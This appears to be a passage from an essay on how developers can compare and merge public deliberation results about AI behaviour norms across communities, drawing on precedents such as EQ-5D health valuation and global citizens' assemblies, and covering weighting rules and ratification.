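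Health economists have run experiments close to this design. The EQ-5D is a questionnaire that describes a person's health on five dimensions, such as mobility and pain, and researchers interview members of the public to find out how good or bad they consider each state of health. *Overview, Update, and Lessons Learned From the International EQ-5D-5L Valuation Work* (Stolk, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) describes how teams in eight places, from Spain to Singapore, each divided participants between the existing interview and a modified one. Most of the modifications made little difference, so researchers could leave them out of the next version. One did help, and it is discussed below in connection with ratifying a merged text. These experiments used individual interviews, and nobody appears to have run an equivalent experiment with groups deliberating on AI norms.

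### Cheaper substitutes

Running every procedure in every group is expensive, but a few *bridging groups* that use more than one procedure can supply part of the missing information. Suppose four communities have held only polls and four others only panels. If two more communities use both, the analyst can use those two to estimate the average effect of holding a panel instead of a poll, then adjust for it to make the results from all ten comparable.

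The bridging communities have to resemble the other communities, or at least vary as much as they do. Suppose the true effect of a panel varies between communities with a standard deviation of 8 points. Even with unlimited participants, two bridging communities would leave a 95% margin of 11 points on the average effect, and eight would reduce it to under 6. The margin for converting a single community's poll would only fall from about 19 points to about 17, because that community may respond unusually to a panel. Bridging communities are therefore much better for correcting an overall average than for estimating what a single community would have concluded.

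A common final ballot requires even fewer resources. Each group discusses the issue in its own way and ends with the same secret vote on the same anchor items. This removes differences in wording, response form and closing rule. It doesn't remove the effect of a longer discussion or a different briefing, so each group should also vote on the same items before it starts.

A developer that can run only one of these should probably choose the two ballots, since they take minutes and produce usable data from every group. The bridging groups become worthwhile when the procedures differ greatly, as a poll and a two-day panel do.

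### What to do with each norm

Once the analyst has results from more than one procedure and community, the developer can decide how to treat each norm. The figures here are hypothetical, and the developer again requires a majority.

| An AI agent should… | A, poll | A, panel | B, poll | B, panel | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| disclose that it is an AI when it contacts someone | 88% | 84% | 90% | 87% | Make it the default |
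| address people formally | 30% | 34% | 78% | 75% | Leave it configurable |
| ask before it pays | 70% | 50% | 60% | 40% | Hold another round |
| mention cheaper rivals to a product the user wants | 71% | 44% | 42% | 68% | Report it as unsettled |

Disclosure is a good candidate for a default because the developer would have reached the same verdict whichever community and procedure it had used. But vague norms also tend to be stable, so the developer should check that people agree about particular cases. A result can also be stable because, for example, a briefing misled everyone in the same way. A large, stable majority can still want something unjust to a minority. To address this, Steingrüber and Baum suggest that experts could add reasons the public missed, or veto some of the reasons it gave. A veto is a serious power, so the developer should publish each one.

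A stable majority is also better grounds for a default, which users can change, than for a rule they can't. OpenAI was less likely to adopt changes from its public consultation when they affected higher levels of its instruction hierarchy. That caution is reasonable when a rule binds everyone, but it gives the public the least influence over the rules that users can't change.

Forms of address differ by community but hardly at all by procedure, so it makes sense to let communities or users choose them. OpenAI acknowledges that no single default will satisfy everyone on some questions, and mentions multiple defaults as possible future work. But letting people choose a setting works badly when others bear the consequences. If 75% of a community wanted agents to conceal that they are AI, the strangers those agents contacted would still have an interest in knowing. A community setting can also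 override a local minority, which is a reason to let individuals change it. Someone still has to choose the initial setting, which many people will never change.

Asking before payment passes in both polls and fails on both panels. Another round should try to learn what changed people's minds. Organisers could give some participants the panel's briefing without any discussion, and hold further panels with different witnesses. If support falls after the briefing alone, the evidence probably caused the drop. If it falls only on some panels, one or two persuasive speakers may have caused it.

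One more round is justified because two panels are only two conversations. But a developer that set out to learn informed opinion already has an answer from those panels, and could use more rounds to avoid a result it dislikes. It should therefore announce in advance how many rounds it will hold. If further panels also reject the norm, and no flaw in their briefing explains it, the developer should accept the result.

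The panel lowered support for the norm on cheaper rivals by 27 points in A and raised it by 26 in B. This could be a true interaction, or the two discussions could have happened to go in opposite directions. Calling the norm unsettled is an honest way to report that the consultation did not produce an answer. The agent will still either mention the rival or not, so the developer has to choose a provisional behaviour and take responsibility for it. The developer could also use "unsettled" to avoid a result that would cost it money. It should therefore define the term before the votes come in, for example as a difference that neither procedure nor community explains after one extra round, and publish the votes whether or not it applies the label.

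### The case for not merging

All four decisions assume that one system serves everyone. A developer could instead give each community its own model or constitution, as the Collective Intelligence Project did for three communities. People can then recognise the rules as theirs, and nobody has to decide how much weight Nigerian influencers should get relative to Sri Lankan journalists. Separate constitutions also preserve knowledge that a merger would probably discard. For example, people who have left prison care a great deal about putting a lawyer before a parole officer, but few others would vote for it.

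However, separate models don't suit every purpose. Because members didn't use the finished chatbots much, the Collective Intelligence Project concluded that the approach fits institutions better than personal assistants. A student can't change how a school district's AI tutor behaves by writing a better prompt, and the same goes for a patient whose hospital uses AI to decide who is seen first. In these cases, a defined community has to live with a common rule.

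Separate constitutions work less well for people who belong to several communities, or to none that has written a constitution, and the developer of a general chatbot still needs a default for these people. They also don't protect outsiders, such as someone who receives a message from another community's agent. A sensible division is to merge judgments on how AI treats people outside the community and on the default for users without a community, and to let each institution govern its own system within those limits.

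### A standard protocol or local ones

Much of this testing would be unnecessary if every group followed the same procedure. The EQ-5D, a health questionnaire, is an example of how a standard can help. In its interviews, people choose between ten years in a state of ill health and fewer years in full health. Someone who is indifferent between ten years in severe pain and six healthy years values severe pain at 0.6. Countries used different protocols for the older version, which made their results hard to compare, so researchers introduced a standard interview with its own software for the newer one.

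The standard wasn't enough at first. Stolk and colleagues report that in the first studies, in 2012 and 2013, some interviewers systematically skipped the explanation of how to rate a state as worse than death, and their respondents never rated any state that way. In response, the researchers monitored interviewers during each study. If at least 40% of an interviewer's first ten interviews looked poor, they retrained that interviewer, and after another ten they could dismiss them and delete their data. Inconsistent answers and differences between interviewers fell sharply. Organisers of deliberation would need similar checks, since two facilitators with the same manual can run very different meetings.

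Countries that used the same standard interview still analysed the answers differently. Spain and England combined two types of answer in their calculations, while the Netherlands, Canada, China and others used only one. Researchers standardised the international protocol so that they could compare countries, and each country kept its own set of values. The EQ-5D is therefore a precedent for measuring communities in the same way, but weaker support for merging their values.

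Repeating a standard procedure can also show whether values have changed. *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*, a page from the drug industry's trade association, the ABPI, reports that NICE confirmed on 27 August 2026 that it would adopt values from the newer questionnaire. NICE assesses whether medicines are cost-effective for Britain's National Health Service. The old British values date from the 1990s, and NICE points to research from other countries that found such values had changed substantially over time. Attitudes to AI could easily change faster, so a merged constitution should include a date by which the developer will consult people again.

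Communities have reasons to resist a standard. *Resisting colonisation, avoiding tropicalisation* (Ross, Ogembo and colleagues, 2022) discusses OECD guidelines meant to make evaluations of deliberation comparable. Melisa Ross welcomes them but asks how to keep processes in poorer countries from scoring badly just because they have less money. Brenda Ogembo, who works for Kenya's parliament, adds that researchers neglect new practices that don't meet Western standards, and that those standards become too expensive for the places that may need deliberation most. Felipe Rey, a Colombian law professor, warns against both exporting northern models and assuming that the Global South needs its own form of deliberation.

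People can have different experiences of the same procedure. *Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis* (Curato, Chalaye and colleagues, 2023) evaluated a 2021 online assembly in which 100 people from around the world deliberated for 68 hours. Some members had poor internet connections or power cuts, and many depended on translators of uneven quality. Members often treated facilitators as teachers and each other as classmates, and were most engaged when they expressed themselves through videos or songs. The researchers deliberately interviewed disadvantaged members, so the findings don't show how common these experiences were. But someone who hears half the discussion through a poor translation hasn't gone through the same procedure as a fluent English speaker, even if the agenda was identical.

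It may be better to standardise what participants are able to do than how they do it. Everyone should understand the trade-off, have a chance to speak, and vote in private on the same items, but one community might learn from a printed briefing and another from a play. This makes the results somewhat less comparable, because the play may be more persuasive, but bridging groups can measure how much that affects the results.

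### A shared core with local additions

World Wide Views, which gives every country the same videos and questions, shows how local material can fit around a common procedure. Participants vote individually at the end of each session (Involve, *World Wide Views*), so the votes amount to a common ballot. *Communities of fate and the challenges of international public participation* (Einsiedel, 2013) reports that Canada's organisers asked to add information about Canada to the briefing for the 2009 consultation on climate change and to hold a session on Canadian issues. The Danish organisers insisted that everyone follow the common process so that results would be comparable.

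The Canadians used the original briefing and added their own session at the end. For an hour and a half, participants discussed the principles their government was taking to the Copenhagen summit, and they concluded that it was not doing enough. Italy also added a local session. Because Canada's session came after the shared votes, it could not change them, but it still gave the Canadians information they would not have got from the international questions.

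When the shared questions come first, people are tired by the time they reach local issues, and those questions have already shaped how they think about the subject. Einsiedel reports apparent inconsistencies between Canadians' answers in the two parts, which the team had no time to explore. With several groups in each country, organisers could have some begin with the local session and see whether their votes on the shared questions differ.

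Communities should also help to write the core. Curato and colleagues recommend involving facilitators in designing the process, opening up control of the agenda, and sharing power over governance with local partners. This takes longer, and some items will not fully satisfy anyone. But a core written by one organisation alone will probably leave out options that matter to other communities, and weighting the votes afterwards cannot make up for those omissions.

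A shared core is useful only if groups report their results. Anyone could hold a local meeting alongside the 2021 Global Assembly, using the same learning materials and a step-by-step toolkit. More than 370 people registered to do so, according to Global Assembly's *Community Assemblies*, but only a small number submitted data. The groups that reported may well have been better organised or more enthusiastic than the rest, so their answers are a poor guide to what all the groups thought.

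Organisers now face the same problem with AI. The Social Science Research Council's *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* summarises a plan to connect community assemblies around the world to international forums, including the 2027 AI summit in Geneva. Davies's *Trialing a Community Conversation on AI for the Citizens' Track* (2026) considers three formats: conversations of up to three hours that anyone can join, assemblies of one or two days, and citizens' assemblies of 30 to 40 hours with members chosen by lottery. Davies is also developing a data standard for recording who took part, and how, so others can filter and combine the results.

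In a one-hour trial with 31 people at a Women's Institute in an English village, Davies planned to end with a vote on which messages to decision-makers mattered most. Time ran short, so participants wrote their messages on cards instead, and 15 cards came back. Some participants also felt that the framing pushed them to embrace AI, which Davies hadn't intended. A list of planned activities would have missed the change of plan and this reaction, so facilitators should record what actually happened. They should also reserve time for a common ballot, since the last item on an agenda is the easiest to drop.

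### Who chooses the merging rule

In the six-community example, the norm passes when communities are weighted by participants but fails when they are weighted by population, so whoever chooses the weights may choose the result. The developer knows its product best, but it also pays for the safeguards that people ask for. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, argues for a citizens' assembly on the pace of AI development that would be independent of both AI companies and national governments. The same concern about independence applies to choosing weights.

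Bachmann and colleagues propose that a deliberative council, advised by experts, could settle such questions, so that developers can't override the public with technical arguments. But if the council disagrees about the rule, it needs another rule to settle that disagreement, and so on without end.

In *How to reach legitimate decisions when the procedure is controversial*, Dietrich proposes that each person name the rule they consider right. The analyst works out what each rule would decide, and the group adopts the decision whose supporting rules were named by the most people in total. Suppose that 40 of 100 participants favour weighting by population, 35 favour equal weights per community and 25 favour weighting by participants. In the example, population weights reject the norm and the other two rules accept it. The norm therefore passes by 60 to 40, although the most popular rule would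 have rejected it.

This method respects people's views about procedure without requiring them to agree on one. Dietrich admits that it is easy to manipulate, because someone who wants the norm to pass can name a rule that would pass it. Participants may also have no considered opinion about weights. Dietrich defends the method only where nobody assumes in advance that some options are closer together than others, so it suits a vote on one norm better than a choice between whole constitutions, some of which may be much more alike than others.

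A practical version would have a small council, with members from every community, choose among two or three rules after seeing how each works on invented votes. The council should choose before anyone knows the real results, since afterwards people will find it hard to judge a rule without thinking of who wins. Publishing the rule early isn't a complete safeguard. *On Decision-Valued Maps and Representational Dependence* notes that results can depend on hidden choices even when researchers follow a plan they registered in advance. Unforeseen problems will also come up, such as two items that turn out to be duplicates. The analyst can then change the rule, provided they explain why and also publish the result under the original rule.

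### Should participants ratify the result?

Participants may not recognise the merged text, especially if someone has reworded it. OpenAI concedes that the only way to know whether people supported its proposed changes would have been to go back and ask them. The EQ-5D interview now includes a check of this kind, the only modification researchers kept from the eight-team experiment. People see the ranking of health states that their answers imply and can flag anything that looks wrong. One in three reconsidered at least one answer. If people are that likely to disagree with a ranking based on their own answers, they could easily disagree with a text that combines their views with other people's.

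The developer should ask separately whether the text fairly reports what the group concluded and whether people accept it as a rule. A group that lost a vote may agree that the report is fair but reject the rule. Each group is the best judge of whether the text reports its conclusion correctly, so the developer should normally correct the text when a group objects to how it was reported. Giving every group a veto over the rule itself would be a mistake, because any veto would leave the model's current behavior in place.

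A ratification vote is also a procedure with its own effects. People who deliberated for two days might approve the text in a five-minute online form months later, after forgetting much of what was argued. Many won't respond. If 60 of 100 participants return and 48 of them accept the text, the developer can report 80% approval, but support among all 100 could be from 48% to 88%.

Participants also cannot consent for everyone else. Steingrüber and Baum explain that the democratic case for imposing norms through AI depends on everyone affected having a say, and a thousand participants are a tiny share of a chatbot's users. They doubt that public input alone can justify such norms, and favour combining it with expert judgment and safeguards against monopoly. Users who can switch to a different system have less to fear from norms they never approved. A developer can also show the merged text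 to a new sample of users to learn at least whether people who never deliberated find it acceptable.

How the developer presents the result may affect whether the losing side accepts it. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026) showed 181 people decisions that went against their stated preferences on subjects such as the minimum wage. Some could first explore a chart of other participants' likely positions and listen to recordings of those participants describing their experiences. This group rated the decisions as more legitimate and reported more trust and understanding than people who hadn't seen the chart, but they weren't consistently more willing to engage with those who disagreed.

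This is encouraging for a developer that has to disappoint a community, and explaining a decision is worth doing anyway. But if a good presentation makes people more willing to accept decisions they oppose, it could also make them more willing to accept a bad merger. The developer should therefore ask each group whether the merged text is accurate before showing the group anything that might persuade it to accept the text.
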